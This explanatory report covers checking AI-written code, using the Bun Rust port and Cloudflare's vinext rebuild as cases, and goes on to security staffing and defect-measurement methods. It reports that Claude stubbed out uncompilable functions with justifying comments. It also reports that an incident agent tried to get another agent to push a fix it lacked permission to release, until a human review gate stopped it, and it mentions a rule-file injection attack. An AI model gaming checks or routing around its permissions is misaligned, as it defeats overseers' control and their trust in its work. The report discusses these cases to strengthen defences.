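Two projects in 2026 used existing human-written tests as the main check on a large amount of AI-written code. Cloudflare's project finished first, but the port of Bun shows the method under better conditions.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and bundles it for release. Its developers wrote 535,496 lines of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and they were tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated the code into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

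The port took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. It added more than a million lines. Sumner read many of them next to the Zig originals and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers, two for each piece of work, were catching discrepancies.

No one could have read the whole port in 11 days, so most of the confidence in it had to come from the tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language of the program they check, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The suite could therefore serve as what Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls a conformance suite. On one version of Linux, it has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.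 Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once everything passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. He reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests.

That assurance was necessary because Claude had taken a shortcut earlier. When told to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

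The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in the developers' debug build and failed in the released one. In another, Claude left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded that limit, but the test suite had passed, so none of its tests reached it.

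One test expected Bun to reject a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting. It failed because the new Rust version used less memory and could read the file. Someone then has to decide whether the limit was a requirement or an accident of the old code. An agent told only to make the tests pass might have made Bun worse so that it rejected the file again.

All the figures come from Sumner, whose employer sells Claude, and the 19 regressions are only those noticed by July. One of Sumner's claims, that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, has independent support, because Willison found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy. The team didn't rely on the test suite alone. After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuously feeding generated input to Bun's file readers, which has led to about 15 fixes.

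### Next.js: a rebuild that passed its tests

Next.js is a widely used framework for building websites, made by Vercel, a competitor of Cloudflare in web hosting. In February 2026 an engineering manager at Cloudflare directed Claude in building a replacement called vinext. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took about a week and cost $1,100. The AI wrote both the code and the tests for each task, and the change was merged if the tests passed. Other AI agents did most of the code review.

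The suite had more than 1,700 tests plus 380 that drove a real browser, and some came directly from Next.js. Faulkner said that vinext covered 94% of Next.js's features. feedthejim, posting on X for the Next.js side, objected that the 94% referred to a 52-item checklist and included partial support, while Next.js has 13,708 test cases. For one feature, vinext had 15 cases and Next.js had 90. Both sides have a commercial interest, but the 94% is clearly a share of checklist items rather than of tests.

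Security faults appeared within days. Next.js lets a website run code before each page, often to turn away visitors who haven't signed in. If the file for this code lacks the function that Next.js expects, Next.js stops with an error, but vinext let every request through. Next.js has a test for this mistake, but nobody had copied it, as southpolesteve explains in *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*. The team had listed vinext's features and looked for tests of each one. Because this feature already had some tests, nobody opened the folder that held the important one. The proposed remedy was to go through Next.js's test folders one by one, including more than 365 in a single part of the suite. vinext's instructions for coding agents now tell them to look for the matching Next.js tests, and give this fault as the reason.

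A review-tool company found a related fault. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes sites with a correctly written protection function that worked during development, but vinext ignored the function in the release build and left the pages open. Sanglé-Ferrière blames the way the team chose its tests. That may be part of the cause, but the test that nobody copied concerns a missing function, and here the function was present. A test run against the release build would have been more likely to find the fault, as with the check that disappeared from Bun's releases.

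Ordinary tests rarely reach some other kinds of fault. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026), a report by a security company, lists 24 findings that a person validated out of 45 from its AI tool, though many share a cause. In the worst, vinext kept the current visitor's details in a place that all visitors shared, so when two requests overlapped, one customer could receive another's session. The tests passed because they sent one request at a time. The shop's test of its invariant should therefore also request Anna's and Ben's invoices at the same moment.

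Another fault involved the cache, which stores recent answers so that a website doesn't have to compute them again. vinext stored each answer by page address and request content but not by visitor, so everyone could get the first visitor's profile. Next.js avoids this by keeping requests that carry login details out of the shared cache. According to Hacktron, that rule is in neither its documentation nor its tests, so copying all 13,708 test cases wouldn't have carried it over. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, notes that people rebuilding software reproduce what they can see.

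Vercel also reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical, according to its chief executive, who posts as rauchg. Vercel, Hacktron and the review-tool company all had something to gain from publicising the faults, but vinext's developer publicly confirmed one of them, and Hacktron says that Cloudflare fixed the ones it reported. Faulkner had warned at the launch that vinext was experimental and less than a week old. The project reached its first beta about 20 weeks later, according to ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js sites on its platform, though it is still in beta.

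Differences between the projects probably explain the results more than the quality of the AI does. Claude translated Bun file by file, so precautions that no test mentioned were usually carried over with the surrounding code. That project also had Bun's own complete test suite. With vinext, Claude wrote new code to match Next.js's documented behaviour and a selection of its tests, so precautions that existed only in the original code could not be carried over. An agent that rebuilt the shop's invoice function from its first two tests could leave out the ownership check and still pass both.

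## Security engineers working inside development teams

Someone has to know that invoices need an ownership check before they can write a test for it. Security engineers are employed to know about such requirements. Companies organise them in four main ways, and many combine several.

### Four ways to organise the work

A central security team reviews designs and code when a development team asks. Because it works across every product, it can notice that the refund page and the gift card page share a mistake. But it sees only what the teams bring to it, often a design document without the code. This arrangement needs few security staff, but the other teams have to wait for reviews. In SC Media's *AI code is creating security bottlenecks faster than it’s solving them*, Julie Davila, who heads product security at the software company GitLab, writes that engineers who used to review 100 lines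 an hour can now face 100,000. The figure is more rhetorical than measured, but when the queue grows faster than the team, developers with a deadline stop asking for reviews.

Security champions are developers who keep their ordinary jobs, get some extra training and answer their own team's security questions. They know their team's undocumented shortcuts, and the role takes each of them a few hours a week. But champions also have features to finish and may know little more about security than their colleagues, yet the company can treat appointing them as protection. Synopsys, a company that has sold security testing tools, reports that the more successful groups of champions meet regularly to compare notes.

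An embedded security engineer sees the team's code, the instructions given to its AI agents and the arguments about deadlines. Embedding is the most expensive arrangement, because one full-time specialist may serve only ten developers. She can also lose her independence. If she helped design a refund page and her manager needs it released on Friday, she is a poor judge of whether it is safe. She should report to the head of security, and a different security engineer should approve any change she helped design. Some teams also make the mistake of using her as a spare developer.

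The last option is to build shared tools that make unsafe code hard to write. The online shop could stop its pages from calling `find_invoice` and give them only `get_invoice`, which requires the customer's identity. A developer or agent who leaves out the identity then gets an error in CI. The tool protects every page that uses it, including pages whose code no person reads, but somebody has to build it and move the old code over to it.

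Memory-safe programming languages, which prevent most of the mistakes that let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, are the best-known example. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) cites Google's Android, where such mistakes fell from 76% of reported serious vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022 as Google wrote more of its new code in these languages. Google warns that this correlation doesn't prove causation. The share can also fall because other kinds of vulnerability increase.

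Cable, whose company Corridor sells security for AI coding, reports that the faults his customers see increasingly involve their own business rules, such as who may open which record. No programming language contains those rules. A shared function can, but only for cases its developers anticipated, and a fault in it affects every page that uses it.

### Staffing for 500 developers

Most published staffing ratios come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey of company security programmes that began in 2008. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) counts about 3,600 security specialists and 7,500 champions for 270,000 developers at 130 firms, or one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36. The report's combined figure of "11,100 security professionals" works out to one for every 24 developers, but two-thirds of them are champions with other jobs.

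The ratio of security specialists to developers has barely changed in years. *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (Security Boulevard, 2019) reports an average of one specialist to 73 developers, and InformIT describes an early count of 26 firms in which security staff equalled 1.13% of developers. At these rates, a company of 500 developers would have six or seven specialists, plus about 14 champions at the rate in the 2023 survey.

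Suppose the 500 developers work in 50 teams of ten, and a champion spends four hours a week on security. The last column of the table converts everyone's time into full-time posts of 40 hours a week.

| Arrangement | Specialists | Champions | Teams with a specialist or champion | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team only | 7 | 0 | 0 of 50 | 7 |
| Three central and four embedded specialists, with champions at the published ratio | 7 | 14 | 18 of 50 | 8.4 |
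| The same specialists, with a champion in every other team | 7 | 46 | 50 of 50 | 11.6 |
| Three central specialists and one embedded in every team | 53 | 0 | 50 of 50 | 53 |

Embedding a specialist in every team takes nearly eight times as many security engineers as the published ratio provides, so most companies have to choose which teams get one. The four embedded engineers might work on login, payments, customer accounts, and the build system with its agent instructions. The three central engineers would build the shared tools, approve the embedded engineers' designs, and cover for them during holidays.

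Seven security engineers can still run out of time. If each developer merges ten pull requests a week and 12% of them touch login or payments, as in the shop's risk tiers, then 600 a week need a security engineer's approval. At 20 minutes each, approvals take 200 of the team's 280 hours. If shared functions for passwords, refunds and invoices cut the share of sensitive changes to 4%, approvals take about 67 hours. Giving developers fewer places to make a dangerous mistake may help more than hiring an eighth engineer.

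The published ratio is also a weak guide to how many specialists a company needs. It describes what firms do, and the firms in the survey had all set up a security group already. The median firm in the early count had 3,000 developers, and a smaller one may need proportionally more specialists because somebody must always be on call. In the 2023 survey, the firms with the lowest security scores had more specialists per developer (3.8%, or 19 people for 500 developers), possibly because many of them are small. Most importantly, the ratio is based on the number of developers, not the amount of code. If agents double each developer's output, a company that keeps one specialist for every 75 developers makes each specialist responsible for twice as many changes.

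### From the first design question to the pull request

Clinton's description of Anthropic is the most detailed account of this work in a company where agents write most of the code. It is the company's own account, published on the website where it sells Claude, and some of the tools it recommends are Anthropic products. Its claims of success still need independent support. The procedures and the one failure it describes are more useful than those claims.

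An embedded engineer starts work on a feature before any code exists. For the invoice page, she might ask who must never see an invoice, whether another program will interpret any text that customers typed, and how the team would find out about a leak over a weekend. These questions matter more when the team uses agents, because agents have only written information to work from.

Someone with security training can change a design. Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning*, describe a software company where an important customer wanted access to settings that were normally hidden. The developers assumed that only their own support staff would reach the feature and had not considered the risks. A security-trained colleague pointed out that an attacker might use it to run commands on the system or gain extra rights. In the discussion that followed,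 the team realised that the feature needed much less access than the design gave it, and shelved the design.

Anthropic has automated much of this stage. At first, a project team submitted a design document to a web application, and Claude compared the design with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and suggested remedies. The company later connected the application to an index of its policies, past decisions and related systems so that Claude could fill in what the document left out. Clinton writes that this saved most of the application security team's time. Once the security team trusted Claude's judgement, it let project teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough.

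Clinton doesn't say how often a project with a low rating later turned out to have a serious fault, and another company would need to know that before copying the rule. The review also matters less than it used to, because Anthropic's teams can build several prototypes of a major feature in hours, so a design mistake no longer wastes months of work. He advises letting the review agents search chat threads, earlier reviews and the code itself, without making developers write a long document first.

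Next, the engineer adds what she has learned to the agents' standing instructions. Companies have long had secure coding guidelines, but developers often didn't read them. Anthropic puts its guidelines in CLAUDE.md instruction files and in instruction sets shared across the organisation. An instruction like "write secure code" is too vague for an agent to act on, but "get invoices only through `get_invoice`" names a function that a reviewer or a program can look for.

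Attackers also target these files. Anderson cites an attack documented by the company Pillar Security, in which hidden instructions in such a file silently compromised the generated code. He recommends protecting the files as carefully as production passwords, with code review, saved versions and a record of every edit. The shop already puts them in its top risk tier, so two people have to approve each edit.

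The engineer also decides which security checks run on each pull request. Anthropic's instruction file tells Claude to run a security review before it opens a pull request. The review looks for places where an attacker could control the input and verifies what it finds. More recently, the company added a tool that comments while Claude is writing. Some customers block the work until the review before the pull request passes, but Anthropic puts its blocking check in CI, where it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

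The security engineer also has to decide how many alerts from older scanning programs people should read. Anderson cites one evaluation in which only 35.7% of a scanner's alerts were correct. In another study, an AI filter removed 92.7% of the false alerts but also hid 22.25% of the real vulnerabilities. If both results held for the same scanner, 1,000 alerts would contain 357 real vulnerabilities, and the filter would leave 325 alerts, of which 278 are real. At three minutes an alert, the filter would save the engineer about 34 hours of reading but hide 79 real vulnerabilities. That may be a reasonable trade for product pages, but she should read the unfiltered list for refunds and logins.

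Introducing a check badly can be worse than waiting. At the company that Tuladhar and colleagues studied, management asked for a scanner to find known vulnerabilities in outside packages. The developers expected warnings because they used many old packages. The scanner failed builds and blocked merges, so the team switched it off by default and filed a ticket for the problems it had found. A comment-only trial, like Cloudflare's, would have let the team work through the old packages and block only the new ones.

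### One fault, from complaint to instruction

A fault that gets past review can teach the team something if somebody follows it up. Suppose a customer called A<B Consulting complains that its invoices are addressed to "A". The support desk records this as a cosmetic fault. The invoice team's security engineer sees the complaint in the team's chat channel and recognises that the PDF package is treating the name as web code, in which "<" starts a command. This is a risk that reviewers should look for in customer input. She confirms on a test copy of the shop that a name containing web code can make the server load an internal address.

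An agent takes a minute to write the fix, which converts special characters into plain text before they reach the PDF package. The customer's full name now appears on its invoices, and many teams would close the ticket at this point.

Instead, the engineer asks an agent to list every place where text from customers ends up in a document. Four more of the shop's 14 kinds of document have the same fault, including the packing slip, which prints a gift message. She checks the search herself, because an agent that looked only for the name of the PDF package would miss the order emails, which use a different package.

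This search used to take much less work than the repairs that followed it. Clinton writes that when a company had to correct the same flaw everywhere, the head of security would spend several quarters lobbying for a share of each department's engineers. Claude now makes such changes, covering tens of thousands of lines, in days. People still have to review them, which for the shop's four documents means reading four short pull requests.

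The next step is a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. It fills every customer field with text that tells the server to load a page from a test machine, produces all 14 documents, and fails if the test machine receives a request. The engineer first runs it on the old code, where it should report five faulty documents. If it reports none, the test is broken. She owns the test, so a developer can't loosen it to get a new document through CI.

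Then she makes the mistake harder to write. The conversion step goes into one shared function, `make_document`, and CI rejects any other file that calls the PDF package directly. Finally, she adds a rule to the agents' instruction file:

```
Create PDFs only with make_document().
Do not call the PDF package directly.
Reason: a company name once made our server
load an address that a customer had chosen.
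```

Knowing the reason for a rule helps an agent, or a new colleague, apply it to cases it doesn't mention. The engineer can also test whether the rule works by asking an agent to build the same new document 20 times without it and 20 times with it, keeping the CI check switched off throughout. If the fault appears in 12 of the documents built without the rule and one of those built with it, the rule is worth keeping. If the numbers are about the same, she should reword or delete the rule, because a long file of useless rules probably makes the useful ones less effective.

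Even a good instruction only makes the fault rarer. The CI check and the test have to catch the remaining cases, so the team shouldn't remove them when the fault stops appearing.

Anthropic runs a similar loop, updating the relevant instruction file when an agent discovers a new class of bug. Clinton warns that the system degrades if a class of bug never reaches the file or if the instructions go out of date. He describes the change in the security engineer's job as a move "from monitoring bugs to monitoring loops". The procedure is sensible but has no published results, since he doesn't report how often the same class of bug came back after an update.

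### Incident review and the agent that asked for help

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and writes the incident report. After a model upgrade, this agent asked another Claude instance to push a fix it couldn't release itself, but a human review gate blocked the attempt.

The agent did this with the permission it had been given to post its findings in company channels. Another agent that could write code was reachable through Slack, so permission to post was in effect a way to request code changes. The agent's permissions didn't need to change for this to happen, because a newer model found a use for them that the old one hadn't.

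Clinton writes that the experience taught his team to draw the boundary "around access and actions" rather than around a model's instructions or the team's beliefs about what a model can do. An instruction such as "do not release fixes" might have stopped the old model but not the next one. A review gate that applies to every change, whoever asked for it, doesn't depend on which model is running.

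The shop can apply the same reasoning by listing what each agent can reach through others. Its incident agent might be able to post in the chat where a coding agent takes requests, and the coding agent might be allowed to merge changes to internal tools without human approval. Together, the two agents could then respond to an alert by changing a live tool with no person involved, which neither could do alone. The shop could make the coding agent refuse requests from other agents, or require a person to approve them. Requiring approval is more practical, because an agent that has diagnosed an incident can often describe the fix well.

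Anthropic lets its agents talk to each other. Clinton says they now normally do so on Slack, and he recommends that agents use the same channels as people. The company sends every tool call and message between agents to its security monitoring system. It treats the agents as a new type of insider threat and raises an alert when one misbehaves. Many companies may not know that their own agents can all contact one another. Anderson notes that platforms for running several agents typically allow this by default, with no check on each request.

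When the embedded engineer reviews an incident, she therefore has to look beyond the faulty line and ask which check should have caught it, which agents were involved, and what each could have done with the access it had. Clinton doesn't say whether the agent's proposed fix was correct, but a good fix released by the same route would have exposed the same gap.

### What the research on embedding shows

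Most research on security specialists in development teams predates coding agents. In the closest studies, researchers took jobs at software companies and recorded what happened.

*An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, 2020) describes how two doctoral students spent a total of a year and a half in one company, writing code, going to meetings and attacking the company's software to see how people reacted. Some vulnerabilities existed because people had knowingly introduced or overlooked them under pressure from customers and other stakeholders. An earlier poster on the project lists some of the reasons staff gave, including that attackers were unlikely to find a bug that had been there for years. The researchers recommend having security experts work side by side with developers. Their findings suggest a limit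 to this, since an expert in the team can explain a risk but can't make a manager pay to remove it.

Tuladhar and colleagues followed a team of five software engineers for eight months. Management had told the team to develop more securely, but for the first three months this produced only compliance tickets, which two engineers worked through on their own. The others called this work "burning cycles", and it did not change how the team worked.

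Then the engineer with security training drew up a model of how someone might attack the product and asked the whole team to discuss it. In three meetings, everyone scored the risk of each known fault, and people whose scores differed had to explain why. In one discussion, the team learned that a secret key was on a public server because it belonged to an installation method customers no longer used, and they moved the key to an internal server. Developers began to ask where to find code for checking input, and added such checks without being told to.

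The team recorded 15 security tickets outside the compliance work. It approved eight and scheduled six, but customer requests later displaced two of those six. In one planning meeting, after discussing the security tickets, the lead engineer proposed to "include some real tickets in here as well".

This doesn't prove that embedding works. The security-trained engineer had been in the team for more than a year and a half and had reported some of the same faults before, but nobody was interested. Management's order, the joint scoring and the demonstration attacks all came later, and any of them could have made the difference. The researcher also found one of the faults and helped build the attacks, so he was part of what he was observing. There was no comparison team, and the study counted tickets and conversations, not the vulnerabilities that reached customers.

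The large surveys, by contrast, cover many companies but give little detail about any of them. In BSIMM14, 88% of the highest-scoring firms have a champions programme, compared with 38% of the lowest-scoring (another passage in the same report gives 20%). Older security programmes tend to have both higher scores and more champions, and Black Duck says it can't tell cause from effect. The score counts security activities, so a high score doesn't mean that a firm's software has fewer faults.

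*Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, is the longest analysis of these data, covering 322 assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. It found that security activities in development teams grew strongly after 2015, while security staff did less policing. Two of the four researchers worked for Synopsys, and the data record which activities a company had adopted, not which faults they prevented. As evidence of results, Weir and colleagues cite research on 2,386 healthcare organisations, which found fewer security failures where organisations had invested in security before an incident rather than in response to one. That finding is a correlation, and it covers all kinds of security spending.

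Newer evidence helps explain why embedding might work, but doesn't test it. *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL Developer Secure Coding Sentiment Practice*, a 2025 survey of 863 people who write code, found that they turn first to their managers and their own teams for help with security. An embedded security engineer would therefore be on a team they already ask. The survey found only a weak link between secure habits and a company's security culture.

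Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), which covers 111 organisations, is the first edition in which AI dominates. It reports that the practice of offering security advice in open chat channels grew by 29%. Black Duck, which sells automated tools, argues that manual review can't keep pace with AI. The survey again records what firms do, without a comparison group. Anthropic's account describes embedded security work with agents in much more detail, but it covers one company and also has no comparison group.

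None of these studies shows that embedding security engineers causes fewer vulnerabilities, with or without AI agents. A company that can afford only four embedded engineers could test this by picking eight teams with similarly risky code, randomly choosing four to get an engineer in the first year, and then comparing the two groups. It should count only the faults that customers or outside researchers reported, because a team with its own security engineer will find more faults itself and would look worse on a total count. Eight teams are too few for a precise answer, but the company would have better evidence than any of these studies provides.

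## Measuring whether the checks work

Team dashboards usually track approvals, test coverage, comments and reverts because the repository host and the CI service produce those numbers automatically. All four can improve while the checks get worse.

### Four numbers that mislead

An approval count shows only how often reviewers clicked approve. The online shop's risk tiers require 75 approvals for every 100 changes, and the shop will record all 75 whether reviewers spend 20 minutes or 40 seconds on each. A rejection count isn't much more informative. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that open-source projects merged many AI-written security patches that were themselves flawed. When projects did reject a patch, the reason was often inactivity or missing tests rather than a clear technical fault.

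Full test coverage can still miss important cases. The invoice function's two tests ran every line, but neither checked a request from the wrong customer. *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur, proposes measuring "verification coverage" instead. Staff from product, engineering and finance list the customer journeys that make or lose money, write down the correct outcome of each, and record how many the team ran from start to finish before a release. For the shop, one journey would be "a customer pays with a voucher and gets a correct invoice". A team could still choose easy journeys, but an accountant can read the list and notice what is missing.

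Comments per pull request go up when reviewers become more careful, when an automated reviewer posts trivia, and when the code gets worse. The jump in substantive comments at Anthropic could therefore reflect a better reviewer or code that needed more correction.

Revert counts miss faults that nobody notices, such as a missing ownership check, and they depend on whether a team reverts faulty changes or corrects them. If an agent can write a correction in a minute, the team may merge it and leave the original change in place, so the revert rate falls even though just as many faults reached customers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the revert rate stayed roughly flat while output tripled. This could mean that faults were no more frequent, or that the team corrected more of them without reverting. In 2024 DORA, a research programme on software delivery, added a broader measure,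 the share of releases that are unplanned fixes. It includes corrections as well as reverts, but it also misses faults that nobody has found.

### Counting the faults that got through

An escaped defect is a fault that passed every check and was found only after release. A single total isn't very useful because it counts a misplaced label the same as a leaked invoice. For each escaped defect, the shop should record the risk tier of the faulty code and the check that should have caught the fault. The table uses made-up data for a quarter in which the shop merged 400 changes a week. It leaves out the few changes to the build system.

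| Check that should have caught the fault | Internal tools | Ordinary product code | Login and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| Automated reviewer | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Human reviewer | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| No check that the shop has | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All escaped defects | 10 | 28 | 9 |
| Per 1,000 merged changes | 5 | 12 | 14 |

The four login and payment faults in the fourth row are more urgent than the product page faults, although a team that wanted to reduce the total would write more tests for product pages, which have the largest number. None of the shop's checks could have caught those four faults, so more of the same checking won't prevent the next one.

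Incident reviewers need a rule for choosing the row. A reasonable one is to pick the check that takes the least effort among those that had the necessary information. For example, the wrong voucher total belongs under tests if the accountants had written their €110 example into the issue. If nobody had written the voucher rule down, no check could have caught the error.

Recent code looks better than old code because customers have had less time to find its faults. The shop can correct for this by counting only faults found within 90 days of the merge, and by waiting until 90 days after a quarter ends to judge it. The count also falls when nobody is looking for faults. Anthropic has a public programme that rewards outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and its own staff carry out simulated attacks, according to Clinton. A company without such sources depends on its customers, who will report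 a wrong total but rarely a security vulnerability.

The time from report to fix measures how quickly the shop fixes flaws that the checks missed. The clock should start with the first report from anyone, including the support desk, where the complaint from A<B Consulting arrived as a cosmetic fault. The shop should publish the median and the slowest tenth for each tier. For known vulnerabilities, it can compare its times with how soon attackers use them. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck on vulnerabilities that attackers used in the first half of 2026. Half had their first confirmed attack within 80 days of publication, compared with 120 days a year earlier. But attackers used about 23% of the vulnerabilities on or before the day of publication, so 80 days is not a safe deadline.

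Silent approvals, meaning human approvals without a written comment, are a better warning than the number of approvals. The shop should count them separately from changes that no person reviewed. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests by agents in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author, though this is a small sample of open-source work. Counting silent approvals is also an imperfect measure, because reviewers can avoid one by typing "checked". But if the share of approvals that are silent rises from 20% to 60% in a quarter for login and payments changes, the shop has a good reason to find out what its reviewers would catch.

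### Planting faults on purpose

The most direct way to measure whether the checks work is to plant faults in the code and see whether the checks catch them. This evaluates every check, including those done by people, whereas mutation testing evaluates only the tests.

A security engineer copies 40 ordinary pull requests and adds one fault to each copy, modelled on faults that escaped in the past. One drops an ownership check, another subtracts a voucher before tax, and another accepts an unregistered return address. The copies go through the usual checks, with a lock that prevents them from merging. Reviewers know that the programme exists but not which changes belong to it. Afterwards the engineer deletes the copies, because an agent looking for examples might imitate them.

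If the checks stop 26 of the 40 planted faults, the catch rate is 65%. With so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so a result of 70% in the next quarter would not be evidence of improvement. The team should also record how many untouched pull requests the checks rejected, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted fault.

Planting faults is the only measure here where the right answer is known in advance, but it can only test for faults that someone thought of. If the AI model that reviews the code also invents the faults, it may choose ones it finds easy to see, so past incidents and outside testers are better sources. Ranking individual reviewers by the results would also be a mistake, because they would start looking for planted faults instead of reading the change.

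### How many automated approvals to re-read

Planted faults measure how well the checks catch known problems. People have to re-read a random sample of an automated reviewer's approvals to find out how often it approves bad changes in ordinary use.

Let p be the share of automated approvals that are bad. A randomly chosen approval is good with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all good with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The team wants no more than a 5% chance of that, since it would then find nothing and feel reassured. Solving for n gives

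n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the team must re-read 299 approvals to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad one. If the reader recognises only half of the bad approvals, the team needs to put p/2 into the formula.

| Share of approvals that are bad | Re-read, if the reader spots all of them | Re-read, if the reader spots half | Hours for the first figure, at ten minutes each |
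|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 499 |

Fifty hours is a full week of review time for the shop's ten reviewers. Detecting an error rate of 0.1% would take them ten weeks, and the shop might not make the necessary 2,995 automated approvals in a quarter. Sampling therefore works for fairly common mistakes, but the shop needs planted faults and tests of invariants for rare ones. If the team re-reads 299 approvals and finds nothing wrong, it can conclude that an error rate of 1% or more is unlikely only if the reader spots every mistake. Mixing a few planted faults into the sample shows how much the reader misses.

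The sample should include a larger share of the changes where a fault would do more harm, as Anthropic's does. Suppose the automated reviewer approves 2,000 changes to internal tools and 500 to ordinary product code in a quarter, 1% of each are bad, and a bad change to product code does 20 times as much harm as one to a tool. The team has time to re-read 300 changes. If it samples in proportion, it reads 240 tool changes and 60 product changes, and can expect to find 2.4 bad tool changes and 0.6 bad product changes. If it reads 50 tool changes and 250 product changes, it can expect to find 0.5 and 2.5. Counting a bad tool change as one unit of harm, the team can expect to catch 14.4 units with the first plan and 50.5 with the second.

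To get an overall rate from the second sample, the team has to weight the results by the number of changes in each group. If it finds five bad approvals among the 250 product changes and none among the 50 tool changes, the raw rate is 5 in 300, or 1.7%. But 2% of all 500 product changes is 10, and the estimate for tools is zero, so the overall estimate is 10 in 2,500, or 0.4%. The zero is uncertain, because finding no bad approvals in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The team should still read some approvals in the lowest tier, because someone may have put a change to refunds there by mistake.

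### Why several checks catch less than expected

Companies often justify a weak check by pointing out that other checks back it up. Suppose that tests catch 50% of faults, an automated reviewer 60% and a human reviewer 30%. If the checks miss faults independently, then out of 100 faults, 50 get past the tests, 20 of those get past the automated reviewer, and 14 of those get past the human reviewer.

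Now suppose that all three checks miss 20 of the 100 faults, perhaps because those faults break a rule that nobody wrote down. The measured catch rates over all 100 faults stay the same, so the tests must catch 50 of the other 80 faults (62.5%), the automated reviewer 60 (75%) and the person 30 (37.5%). About 5 of those 80 escape (80 × 0.375 × 0.25 × 0.625). With the 20 that no check can catch, about 25 defects escape instead of 14.

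Adding a second AI reviewer as a fourth check, one that catches half of all faults but has the same blind spots, would reduce the 25 escaped faults to about 22. If the shop instead paid someone to attack the running product, and that person caught only 30% of faults but was as likely to catch the invisible ones as the rest, about 17 would escape. The person would catch fewer faults overall than the AI reviewer but reduce escapes more, because they would miss different faults from the existing checks.

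This matters most when the same family of models writes and reviews the code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which used a detector to label AI-written code in the 1,000 top GitHub repositories, found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects and suggests that shared models spread them. Models can still catch many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that certain AI-written programs were open to attack. When the models reviewed their own code, they identified 70 of 89 proven vulnerabilities (78.7%). Six industry scanning tools together missed 97.8% of the vulnerabilities the solver had proved. The same model is therefore worth using as a reviewer, while six tools of a similar kind can together catch very little. Running the same review again may well miss many of the remaining 19 vulnerabilities, which is a reason to add a different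 kind of check.

The pooling experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that buying a second model is not a dependable way to get that difference. A test based on the accountants' worked example, a reviewer who knows the product, or an attack on the running system brings in information that the model didn't have.

The planted faults can show whether two checks miss the same faults. If the automated reviewer misses 20 of the 40 and the human reviewers miss 16, about 8 would get past both if the checks were independent (40 × 0.5 × 0.4). If 14 get past both, the checks tend to miss the same kinds of faults, and those 14 are the best guide to what kind of check to add.

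### How many faults in AI-written code reach users

The only public count of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written changes has large gaps. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly number grew from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* notes that in September, the tracker's data still ended in March.

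Vibe Security Radar takes a published vulnerability, finds the edit that fixed it, and uses the repository's history to trace the faulty lines to the edit that introduced them. It then looks for an AI tool's signature on that earlier edit, and an AI model judges whether the edit caused the vulnerability. The researchers scanned 46,831 security notices, but only 24%, or about 11,200, had a fix to trace. The 78 cases linked to AI tools are 0.7% of those. Many of the other vulnerabilities are probably in code from before coding agents existed, so the low share doesn't show that AI-written code is safer.

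Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number is five to ten times what it detects. He gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on AI-written code. OpenClaw has more than 300 security notices, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most of the AI signatures. Claude Code appears most often in the list. Zhao says this is mostly because it always leaves a signature, while some Copilot suggestions leave no trace.

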